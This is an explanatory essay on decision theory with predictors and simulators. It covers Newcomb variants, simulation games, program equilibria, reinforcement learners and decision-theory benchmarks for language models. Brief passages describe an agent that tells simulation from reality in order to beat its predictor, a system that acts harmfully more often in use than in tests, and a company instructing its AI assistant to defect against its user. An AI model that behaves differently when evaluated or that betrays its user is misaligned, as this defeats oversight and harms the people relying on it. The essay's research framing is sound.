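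A thirder's beliefs depend on what she expects to do. If her rule is to take Left, the predictor almost never leaves a real bomb, so when she sees a bomb she should be practically certain that she is the copy. She takes Left, because taking Right would make the predictor plant a real bomb, and the original would follow the Left rule and die. If her rule is to take Right, the copy and the original both see a bomb, so she has an even chance of being either. She takes Right, because taking Left would save the original $100 if she is the copy but kill her if she is the original. Both rules are ratifiable, so CDT permits an agent that might be simulated to take Left, as FDT recommends, but also permits it to pay the $100 and take Right. If the agent somehow knows that it is the original, CDT requires it to pay.

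## How do imperfect simulators change games between agents?

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which follows a fixed rule and has no stake in the outcome, a predictor that is also a player in a game has its own payoffs. It must therefore decide whether forecasting is worth the effort and how to act on the forecast.

Suppose each of two players may pay c to give the other b, where b is larger than c. Paying counts as cooperating and keeping the money as defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are:

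| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other player does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other player is a predictor that cooperates if and only if it forecasts that the agent will cooperate. It cooperates with probability p₁ if the agent's rule is to cooperate, and p₀ if the rule is to defect.

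Value of cooperating = p₁b − c

Value of defecting = p₀b

Suppose an agent can give up c to provide b to a predictor, which cooperates with probability p₁ if the agent cooperates and p₀ if it defects. The agent's expected payoff from cooperating exceeds that from defecting by (p₁ − p₀)b − c. Since p₁ − p₀ is the predictor's responsiveness, Δ, cooperating is better when Δb > c. If the predictor's errors are random and symmetric, Δ is 2R − 1, where R is its reliability, and the condition becomes R > (1 + c/b)/2. This has the same form as Lewis's threshold for Newcomb's problem. With b = 3 and c = 1, R must be above 2/3.

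The threshold for the boxes is so low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. For real favours, the ratio of b to c is rarely that high. If b is only 1.25 times c, R has to exceed 0.9.

The calculation assumes that the predictor rewards cooperation. But a predictor with the payoffs in the table would get 1 more by defecting, whatever it forecast, so a theory of such games has to explain why it doesn't always defect.

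### Players who expect others to see through them

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use the same game to explain why people cooperate with strangers in experiments. Each player initially intends to cooperate, and believes that if they defect instead, the other player will notice with probability α, perhaps from a guilty expression, and defect too. Each also believes that an opponent who notices nothing will cooperate with probability β.

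Keeping to the plan is worth βb − c, and switching is worth (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

αβb ≥ c.

The player's estimate of Δ is αβ. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who is sure that the other will otherwise cooperate needs α to be at least 1/3. An opponent with α = 1/3 never mistakes a cooperator for a defector and detects a third of defectors, so its average success rate is 2/3, the same threshold as before.

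A CDT agent can accept this reasoning because each cause comes before its effect. The change of plan causes the guilty look, which causes the other player's response.

The argument extends to groups, as in a public goods game where each of N players has $1 and may put it into a common pool. Every dollar in the pool pays each player ρ, which is less than $1. Under the same assumptions, contributing is worthwhile when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ, because each of the other N − 1 players might notice a defection. With ρ = 0.5 and αβ = 0.2, this requires at least six players. Experimenters have indeed found that people contribute more in larger groups and when ρ is higher, and that they cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller.

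However, the players in these experiments are typically anonymous and play over computers, so they can't see each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern answer that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where these beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". In that case, α describes what the players believe, while the real Δ may be zero. The theory also lets α and β take any value, so it explains which changes make people cooperate more but not how much a given person will cooperate.

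### Paying to simulate

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, describe the translucent players' situation as "free but unreliable simulation". In their own model, simulation is perfectly accurate but costs money. They also point out that writers on Newcomb's problem generally fix the predictor's behaviour in advance, whereas their simulator chooses strategically.

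In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from the company Bobble. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If she trusts it and Bobble has instructed it to defect, she loses her savings and Bobble takes $150,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would defect if she trusted it, so she walks out.

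Bobble then shares some of the assistant's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. The assistant can't tell whether it is being simulated, or at least can't act differently if it is. Bobble picks the assistant's instructions before the simulation, so its choice causes the simulation's result, and CDT and EDT recommend the same choice.

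If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating, and Bobble would then have an incentive to defect. So it isn't stable for Alice always to simulate and Bobble always to cooperate. A stable outcome has to be a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one such equilibrium, both players randomise.

If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting blindly is worth $25,000 × (1 − d) − $100,000 × d to Alice, and simulating is worth $25,000 × (1 − d) − $7,000. She is indifferent between the two only when d = 7%. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating, and $150,000 from defecting if Alice trusts it blindly. It is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if she trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6. At these probabilities, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

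The same calculation works for other prices.

| Price of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83.3% | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83.3% | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83.3% | $6,250 |

How often Alice simulates depends on how tempting defection is for Bobble, so she doesn't simulate more when simulation gets cheaper. The cost of simulation instead affects how often Bobble defects. If simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice does better to walk out. Even when it is cheap but not free, there is a second equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating, so the option to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

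Kovařík and colleagues prove that the result holds for a wide class of games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could publicly commit to an act. Given a technical condition about ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

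In other games, simulation can do harm. If two players each pick a number and the first wins by matching the second, simulation helps only the first. Simulation can also hurt the simulator. In one game, the simulated player's best act when it can't be predicted gives the simulator a payoff of 2 and itself 1. If it expects the simulator to predict its act and respond, it does better with a different act, which gives the simulator 1 and itself 2. The simulator would therefore prefer to be unable to simulate, even if simulation were free.

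Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Two people could start a business worth 100 to each, and the second would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the first has almost no chance of guessing the password and a wrong guess means prison, so the business goes ahead. If the first can cheaply simulate the second, the first would learn the password and steal the money. The second foresees this and refuses to start the business.

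### When the simulator learns only the odds

An accurate simulation of a program can still fail to predict what the program will do if the program uses random numbers that the simulator can't reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that predicts only the probability of each act.

In one trust game, Bob sends a robot to borrow $100,000 from Alice. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, both gain $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000.

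Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would gain by sending one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still lend to it after seeing the odds. He can go on reducing the probability of cooperation, p, as long as lending remains worthwhile for her:

$20,000 × p − $100,000 × (1 − p) ≥ 0,

or p ≥ 100/120, about 83.3%. At p = 85%, Alice would just recover the $2,000 she paid for the simulation, but Bob needn't stop there, because she has already spent that money when she decides whether to lend. At 83.3%, her expected gain from lending is zero, so paying to simulate leaves her $2,000 worse off. She therefore doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to cooperate at all, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

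Bob exploits the same weakness as the agent that one-boxes slightly more than half the time against a predictor that forecasts the agent's more likely choice. Kovařík and colleagues show that, in general, learning the odds can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

It can help to let Alice trust Bob partially, instead of only trusting him fully or walking out. Suppose that under partial trust, cooperation earns each of them $10,000 and defection costs her $25,000, which Bob receives. The robot can't tell which kind of trust it has. Alice now prefers full trust only if p is at least 75/85, about 88.2%. Bob no longer wants p to be just below that figure, because he would lose the larger profits from full trust. At 88.2%, full trust is still worth about $5,900 to Alice before the cost of simulating.

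In the resulting equilibrium with these payoffs, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sends one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. On average, Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob gains about $17,200.

Giving the simulator less information can also be better for everyone. A simulator that learns only the odds of each choice can't learn a randomly generated password, so the business that collapsed under perfect simulation can survive. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to prove that in some games, simulation benefits both players only if the simulator can't predict the random choices. A more accurate simulator therefore doesn't always make cooperation easier.

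### Programs that simulate each other

In the cases so far, only one player predicts the other. If both players predict, each prediction depends on the other prediction. Game theorists study this with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that reads the opponent's source code and then acts on the player's behalf.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting anything else. But it is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make the two defect against each other, as Oesterheld points out in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview that Filan published in 2026.

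Another idea is to simulate the opponent's program and copy its move. This works even if the opponent's code contains extra spaces, but when two such programs play each other, each keeps simulating the other and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes that the program cooperate immediately with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

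Two copies of the program now finish when they play each other, because every level of simulation has the same chance of ending the chain. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 levels on average, counting the program that started it. The last level cooperates and every earlier level copies it, so both players always cooperate if simulation is exact. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates 5% of the time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

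The program's responsiveness to an opponent that always plays the same way is 1 − ε, so with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating with it yields a higher payoff than defecting for any ε below 2/3. Unlike the predictor at the start of this section, the player who submits the program has a reason to reciprocate, because the opponent can read the code and would not cooperate with a program that always defects.

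Small errors in simulation matter more here than in Newcomb's problem, because they accumulate along the chain. The following calculation is made here and does not come from Oesterheld. Suppose each level misreads the result of the level below with probability e, independently of the others, so that it takes cooperation for defection or the reverse. Let x be the probability that a copy of the program cooperates against another copy. Every level faces the same situation, so

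x = ε + (1 − ε) × [(1 − e)x + e(1 − x)].

Solving for x gives

x = [ε + (1 − ε)e] / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2e)].

With ε = 0.05 and e = 0.01, this is 0.0595/0.069, or about 86%. A larger ε shortens the chain and reduces the damage, but gives more to opponents that always defect.

| ε | Average levels in the chain | Cooperation between two copies, 1% error per level | Cooperation with an opponent that always defects |
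|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 66.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 86.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 96.3% | 20.8% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 99.0% | 50.5% |

With errors, submitting the same program as the other player is also no longer the best reply. At ε = 0.05, a player who submits a copy gets about 1.72 on average, while one who submits a program that always cooperates gets about 1.97, because that program never passes on a mistaken defection. But if one player always cooperates, the other does best to defect, so the cooperative equilibrium no longer holds.

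The two copies' records would also mislead an observer, because they show no predictive skill. Each player's program runs its own chain with its own random numbers, so its simulation predicts cooperation about 85.5% of the time whether or not the opponent's real program cooperates in that game. The simulation is therefore right about 85.5% of the time when the opponent cooperates and 14.5% of the time when it defects, which averages one half. Yet if the opponent switched from a program that always cooperates to one that always defects, the player's probability of cooperating would fall from 99% to 6%, so Δ is about 0.93.

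With three or more players, the method can fail even when every simulation is exact. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that a program that simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, this average exceeds one and the total can grow without limit. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but if the simulated opponent defects, the program can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

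They solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation there will be. Each program then simulates every player at all the earlier levels, so the process ends and each program has access to the whole history. With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach together and that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't sustain some of the outcomes that programs checking for identical code can.

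Instead of simulating the opponent, some programs cooperate if they can *prove* that the opponent will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program of this kind and the ε program cooperate with each other in equilibrium, so the players don't have to agree on a method of forecasting in advance. It would be hard to prove what a large neural network will do, whereas simulating it only requires running it.

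### Is the predictor another player?

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts a choice that the agent then faces. With transparent boxes, it forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million, which the agent may never see. This second kind of predictor is arguably another player in effect, because it responds to the agent's plans for situations that may not arise, as players in games often do.

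In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A proposer who expects the responder to reject a low offer makes a fairer one. The responder then gets more money because they were willing to reject a low offer, even though they never had to reject one.

MacAskill's Bomb case looks like a game in which the predictor is an extortionist. A criminal attacks a company only if he predicts that it would pay a ransom, since attacking a company that refuses is costly. A company with a policy of refusing will rarely suffer an attack. If the criminal misjudges it, however, the company has to choose between paying and bearing a larger loss, much as the agent must choose between paying $100 and taking the box with the bomb. On this view, FDT advises the agent in the Bomb case to keep a commitment that usually works,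 even when keeping it leads to a large loss. Game theorists have long argued over whether to keep such commitments.

We can describe any predictor this way, since we can always invent preferences that would make its behaviour optimal. But the description adds something only if the predictor would behave differently when its incentives changed. A real extortionist would, but the predictor in the Bomb case wouldn't, because MacAskill stipulates what it does.

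Suppose the ransom is $100,000, attacking a company that refuses to pay costs the criminal $50,000, and the criminal's forecasts are right 95% of the time for payers and refusers alike. If half of all companies would pay, a forecast of payment is 95% likely to be correct, and attacking is profitable. If only 2% would pay, a forecast of payment is only about 28% likely to be correct, because most such forecasts are about refusers. Attacking would then lose the criminal about $8,000 on average, so they stop attacking anyone. R is 0.95 in both cases, but whether the criminal acts on a forecast of payment depends on how other companies behave.

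The comparison doesn't settle whether a company that has already suffered an attack should refuse to pay. CDT and FDT disagree about this for the same reason they disagree about the bomb.

### When the simulator chooses its own accuracy

A causal graph with a fixed error rate on the arrow to the prediction assumes that the rate stays the same when other things in the game change. This assumption is reasonable for a machine with a random fault, but not for Alice.

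Alice's simulations of Bobble's assistant never make a mistake. If Bobble cooperates, she always trusts it. If it defects, she trusts it only when she doesn't simulate, which is one time in six. Her responsiveness, Δ, is therefore 5/6. This makes Bobble indifferent, since defecting is worth $150,000 × (1 − Δ) and cooperating is worth $25,000. If Bobble could steal $250,000 instead, Alice would have to simulate 90% of the time to keep it indifferent, and Δ would rise to 0.9. Bobble would still defect 7% of the time. The noise in the arrow from Bobble's choice to Alice's response depends on Bobble's payoffs, so it isn't an independent error term.

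Other models let the simulator choose how much accuracy to buy. Kovařík, Hammond and their co-authors mention games with espionage, in which a player pays for a noisy signal of the other's act, and oracle games, in which the chance of learning the act depends on how much the player pays. In such games, R depends partly on the player's choice. A player is likely to spend more on accuracy when a mistake would greatly reduce its payoff or when it is unsure what the other will do.

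A fixed arrow can still work for some questions. If Bobble secretly changes its instructions once, the change doesn't affect Alice's decision whether to simulate, so Bobble can use a Δ of 5/6 to predict the outcome. But suppose Bobble adopts a rule of always cooperating and Alice comes to know this. Simulating would no longer be worth $7,000 to her, so she would stop, and Δ would fall to zero. Bobble could then defect without her noticing, and its past record would no longer be a good guide to its behaviour. To predict the effect of a lasting change in an agent's rule, the graph needs a node for the simulator's accuracy, with arrows into it from the price of simulating, the payoffs and what the simulator expects the agent to do.

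## How should agents that face simulators be evaluated?

Bobble's best instructions depend on whether it is making one secret change or adopting a lasting rule that Alice will come to know about. Any judgement of how well an agent chooses is ambiguous in the same way. An evaluator can assess a single act, the rule behind it, or what would happen if everybody followed that rule, and may reach opposite verdicts on the same agent depending on which they assess.

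### Three standards of success

Someone who evaluates single acts looks for the act that earns the most given the prediction already made, which for the boxes is always two-boxing. Someone who evaluates rules looks for the rule that would earn an agent the most, counting the rule's effect on the prediction. Someone who evaluates populations, like Sjölander's policy-maker, looks for the rule with the highest average payoff if everyone follows it.

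| Predictor | Best act given the prediction | Best rule for one agent | Best rule for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each agent's rule, with 1% random errors | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Fills every box if most people one-box | two-box | two-box | one-box |
| Looks only at nationality, using old records | two-box | two-box | two-box |

The middle row is Neal's impersonal problem, where the forecast depends on everyone's rules but hardly at all on one person's.

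The standard for evaluating single acts assumes that the predictor has finished predicting before the agent chooses. An agent that may be the predictor's simulation can't assume this, which is why one-boxing can be the right choice for it under CDT.

Some writers, such as Topper (2020) in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, set FDT against other decision theories in competition. Topper suggests adopting whichever theory maximises utility most effectively. But the winning theory may not be the best one for everyone to follow. If nearly everyone one-boxes in the middle row, the few two-boxers get $1,001,000 each. If richer agents have more descendants, two-boxers will spread until they are the majority, and every box will then be empty.

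Neal finds the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers, each of whom can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. If people from one population pair up at random, those who send the million end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who don't. Those who send it can end up richer on average only if people pair up within groups and some groups are more cooperative than others.

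### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Neal quotes a version by Ahmed and Price, who say that one-boxing "has a better average return". They suppose that the predictor is right 95% of the time, so one-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000. Neal points out that the argument should work just as well at 51% accuracy, where the averages are $510,000 and $491,000.

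Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They say one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them a full box, not because they chose well from the options they had. A two-boxer with an empty box could have had $1,000 or nothing, and took the $1,000. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *ACDT* similarly compares the predictor to someone who offers $1,000 only to people who believe that 19 + 2 = 20, a belief that would earn them money but still be false.

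The comparison is imperfect, because we can tell that the sum is wrong without knowing about the offer. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor pays for a choice, whatever the reasons behind it, and the two sides disagree about whether that choice is irrational. The reply therefore assumes that we should judge acts with the prediction held fixed, while the taunt assumes that we should judge agents by how much they earn by following their rules.

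Average returns aren't enough even for judging decision rules. One-boxers facing the nationality predictor are far richer than two-boxers, yet an agent that switched to one-boxing would gain nothing and lose $1,000. Asking two-boxers why they aren't rich is a good objection only if the prediction depends on the agent's rule.

Neal also reports a reply by John Pollock, who imagines a predictor that checks which of two variants of a gene a person has. Pollock says that if both variants are equally common, a rational person who takes both boxes will receive $501,000 on average. Neal would also take both boxes in such cases, but he objects that someone who expects $501,000 doesn't believe the predictor is probably right about them, so they aren't facing Newcomb's problem. Pollock later acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that whatever property the predictor uses may force a person to take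 one box, but Neal doesn't see why free will should come into it.

When the predictor uses ordinary statistics, Neal rejects the argument that two-boxing is a mistake because one-boxers end up richer. He does think two-boxing is a mistake against a simulator, but for a different reason.

### What a learner finds out by trying

An agent that doesn't know how its predictor works might try to learn from experience. Suppose it one-boxes by habit but tries two-boxing in a random 1% of games. If the predictor forecasts only the habit, the opaque box is full during a trial, and two-boxing earns $1,001,000. If the predictor also foresees the trial, the box is empty, and two-boxing earns $1,000. If it foresees a fraction f of the trials, they earn an average of

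$1,001,000 − f × $1,000,000.

Two-boxing therefore looks better than one-boxing unless the predictor foresees more than one trial in 1,000.

With f = 0, the learner concludes that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it switches to two-boxing. The predictor forecasts the new habit and leaves the box empty. If the learner compares only games played under its current habit, it finds that two-boxing earns $1,000 and an occasional trial of one-boxing earns nothing. Its experience then supports two-boxing, even though the switch reduced its earnings by $999,000 a game.

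A learner that keeps a running average for each act does better. Suppose it has tried two-boxing ten times, earning $1,001,000 each time, when it switches to two-boxing as its usual act. The first empty box lowers its average for two-boxing to about $910,000. Its average for one-boxing is $1,000,000, so it switches back, and it will need another 990 successful trials of two-boxing, or about 99,000 games, before the average for two-boxing is higher again. This learner one-boxes nearly all the time, although it never settles permanently on either act.

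In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied which policies a learner can settle on. Their "value-based" learners estimate the reward from each act and come to choose the acts with the highest estimates. In their environments, outcomes depend on the agent's policy as well as its acts. In one example, a company runs a trial of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know that day's style, so they treat the car the same way every day. If the company then makes every car careful, drivers may learn this and start cutting the cars off, which the trial could not have revealed.

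In this version of Newcomb's problem, the sure prize is 5 and the large prize is 10. If the agent's policy is to one-box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p.

Value of the act of one-boxing = 10p

Value of the act of two-boxing = 10p + 5

Average reward of the policy = 5 + 5p

Given any policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But the best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10, and the worst is to two-box every time, which earns 5.

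Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, and its estimates would become accurate for every act, the policy must be ratifiable. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, so a learner that settles must settle on the worst policy available. The proof requires the learner to keep trying both acts. A learner that stops two-boxing can one-box forever, because it never discovers the extra 5.

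Value-based learning doesn't always go wrong.

| Problem | Policies a learner can settle on | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box (earns 5) | Always one-box (earns 10) |
| Matching a copy's choice, for 2 if both choose a and 1 if both choose b | Always a (2), always b (1), or a one third of the time (0.67) | Always a (2) |
| Death's forecast, with a milder penalty in Aleppo | Aleppo two thirds of the time (6.67) | The same |

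A ratifiable policy exists whenever outcomes change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may not reach it. In simulations of the Death problem, learners reliably found the right mixture if they reduced the randomness of their choices slowly enough. Other simulations used a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, and the opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as the learner. Some learners in this game kept changing the move they favoured, staying with each one longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that these learners never settle.

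These difficulties depend on whether the predictor forecasts the agent's act or its policy. Bell and colleagues note that if it predicts the *act* with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a learner. This may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016). In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that standard learning algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility in Newcomb's problem, as one would expect if the predictor foresees each trial. Bell and colleagues think that forecasting the policy is more realistic for AI systems, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can calculate the probability of each choice.

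A learner could avoid the problem by attaching values to whole policies instead of acts. It would follow one policy long enough for the predictor to respond, then another, and compare the results. In the version with prizes of 5 and 10, it would find that always one-boxing earns twice as much as always two-boxing. Earlier work by other researchers shows that such learners end up with whichever of the policies they consider EDT favours. Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical this is.

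An agent's behaviour can depend on the decision theory of whoever assigns its rewards, as well as on its own. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, which scores acts by their expected utility. An overseer that uses CDT and hasn't looked in the boxes, for example, will score two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever it believes about the boxes' contents.

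### An agent that knows the predictor's accuracy

The experiments in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* use an agent that evaluates whole policies. The agent considers a range of probabilities of one-boxing, works out what each would earn given how the predictor responds, and adopts the best. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy α, always one-boxing earns $10α on average and always two-boxing earns $11 − $10α. The two are equal at α = 0.55.

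Over 1,000 episodes at each level of predictor accuracy α, the agent two-boxed when α was below 0.55, one-boxed when it was above, and on average earned the most that any policy could. That maximum falls from $6 at α = 0.5 to $5.50 at 0.55, then rises to $10 for a perfect predictor. A slightly skilled predictor is worse for the agent than one that guesses, because it more often leaves the box empty for a two-boxer but isn't accurate enough to make one-boxing the better choice.

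The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn to deal with a predictor. The paper acknowledges that there is nothing to learn. It also says that EDT recommends one-boxing here, so the agent's advantage in this problem is only over CDT.

The paper does test learning, but without a predictor. The agent chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which gives a reward more often. In risky worlds, that option can also lead to a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worst, while an ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability. When 99% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent started with a probability of only 1%, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that started with the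 right probability did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse because of its caution. Its median shortfall from the best possible result was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability.

### Inferring arrows from experience

In *ACDT*, Armstrong proposes an agent that learns which causal graph it is in. Like a CDT agent, it removes the arrows into its decision. It then considers possible arrows *from* its decision to every other variable, including the prediction, and keeps the graph that best predicts what it observes. Finally, it chooses as a CDT agent would in that graph. Armstrong takes no position on whether an added arrow represents backward causation, a predictor or something else.

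If the agent has tried both one-boxing and two-boxing a few times, Armstrong expects it to find that a graph with an arrow from decision to prediction fits better, so it will one-box. That is right if the predictor foresees each trial. If the predictor forecasts only the agent's habit, the box is full whichever act the agent tries, and the ordinary CDT graph fits well.

A longer record could still lead the agent to add the arrow. Suppose it plays 1,000 games with a habit of one-boxing and 1,000 with a habit of two-boxing, and goes against its habit in 1% of the games in each set. The predictor always forecasts the habit.

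| | Box full when it one-boxes | Box full when it two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| While one-boxing is the habit | 990 of 990 | 10 of 10 |
| While two-boxing is the habit | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 |
| All games | 990 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |

Over all the games, the record looks like that of a predictor with an R of 0.99, and an arrow from the act to the prediction fits it well. But once we hold the habit fixed, the act makes no difference to the prediction. The arrow should start from the agent's rule, as it does in mechanised causal graphs. Armstrong suggests, for a different problem, that it would be more natural to draw the arrows from the agent's policy or code.

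A causal decision theorist will object to the added arrow even when the predictor foresees each trial, because the trials are then not outside interventions. Armstrong answers that we learned what causes what from experience, and that in a world full of predictors we would have formed a different view of causality.

Armstrong's agent can also learn that a causal arrow is missing. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor knows whether this is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Every homeowner who gets the letter and pays turns out to have no termites, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying doesn't remove termites. Armstrong expects his agent to learn, after enough cases, that its decision affects whether the letter arrives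 but not whether there are termites, and therefore to refuse to pay.

To learn this, the agent would have to include the houses that received no letter. Among people who got one, those who paid lost $1,000 and those who refused lost $1,000,000, so a "Why ain'cha rich?" argument based only on these people would favour paying. Across all houses, termites are equally common among payers and refusers, but payers also lose $1,000 whenever a letter comes.

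Armstrong admits that the agent learns slowly and needs many examples unless it starts with suitable expectations. It must also discover that what happens to similar agents is evidence about its own situation. If it never sees the outcome of a choice, it can't test whether the causal arrow exists.

### Copying and rerunning an AI system

An evaluator can make a software agent face the same decision a thousand times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which is impossible with a human. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues propose testing agents in environments that simulate them and respond to their hypothetical behaviour. They argue that to do well, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever the environment responds to, which here includes the agent's own behaviour.

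In Neal's scenario, a copy perfectly forecasts a digital participant's behaviour only if both receive the same inputs, so the participant can't, for instance, have a camera that shows it the world outside the computer. Neal doesn't count this as the standard Newcomb problem, which is about human decisions. He also wonders whether the copy would be a second conscious being if some colours looked barely perceptibly different to it, enough to create a tiny chance of different behaviour. That chance matters to an evaluator whether or not the copy is a second conscious being.

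Running a deterministic program twice on identical inputs gives no new information. If the program chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, each run is a sample, and a small number of runs can easily miss a rare act.

| Independent runs | Chance of never seeing an act with a 1% probability | Probability an act could have and still escape notice 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 25.9% |
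| 100 | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

More runs reduce this sampling error, but not a mismatch between the test and actual use. Suppose a system performs some harmful act 1% of the time in tests and 5% of the time in use, because the tests lack something that prompts it. With ten runs, the estimate will typically be about three percentage points away from 1%. With 100,000 runs, it will be within a few hundredths of a point of 1%, but still about four points below the true rate in use.

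The same distinction affects what an agent can gain from a predictor. Bell and colleagues point out that even a predictor with access to an agent's source code may be unable to extract the exact probabilities of its acts, but it can always estimate them by sampling. Suppose a predictor runs ten copies of the agent and fills the opaque box only if all ten one-box. An agent that two-boxes 1% of the time passes this test in 90.4% of games. It earns about $904,400 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for an agent that always one-boxes. Sampling error doesn't make occasional two-boxing profitable, because the copies are as likely to two-box as the original.

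But an agent that can tell the simulation from the real game, as in the example of the clock, will collect $1,001,000 whether the predictor runs ten copies or a million. To predict its real choice correctly, the predictor has to remove the difference between the two situations or learn about the agent in some other way.

### Questions for language models

Researchers have also tested language models on written versions of Newcomb's problem and related problems. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of such questions in 2024, now known as DTBench. Among the models they tested then, those that reasoned better about the problems tended to favour EDT. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the dataset has 537 multiple-choice questions, nearly all original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers.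 The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, and have no official answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. Anthropic has since combined them with two other benchmarks in an index of conceptual reasoning.

A high capability score shows that a model can work out what a theory such as EDT recommends in an unfamiliar case. A model could do this perfectly and still follow CDT in its own decisions, just as philosophers can explain theories they reject.

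Two sources give some evidence of recent models' attitudes to decision theory. The forum post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that all the leading models one-box, but presents this as an exploration that would ideally have thousands of runs per model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that when asked for the correct decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Such consistent answers make a large sampling error unlikely on this question, but they don't show what either model would do in a game.

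The main experiment in the same post tested whether training can change a model's views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each earns p on average, so always cooperating is the best policy.

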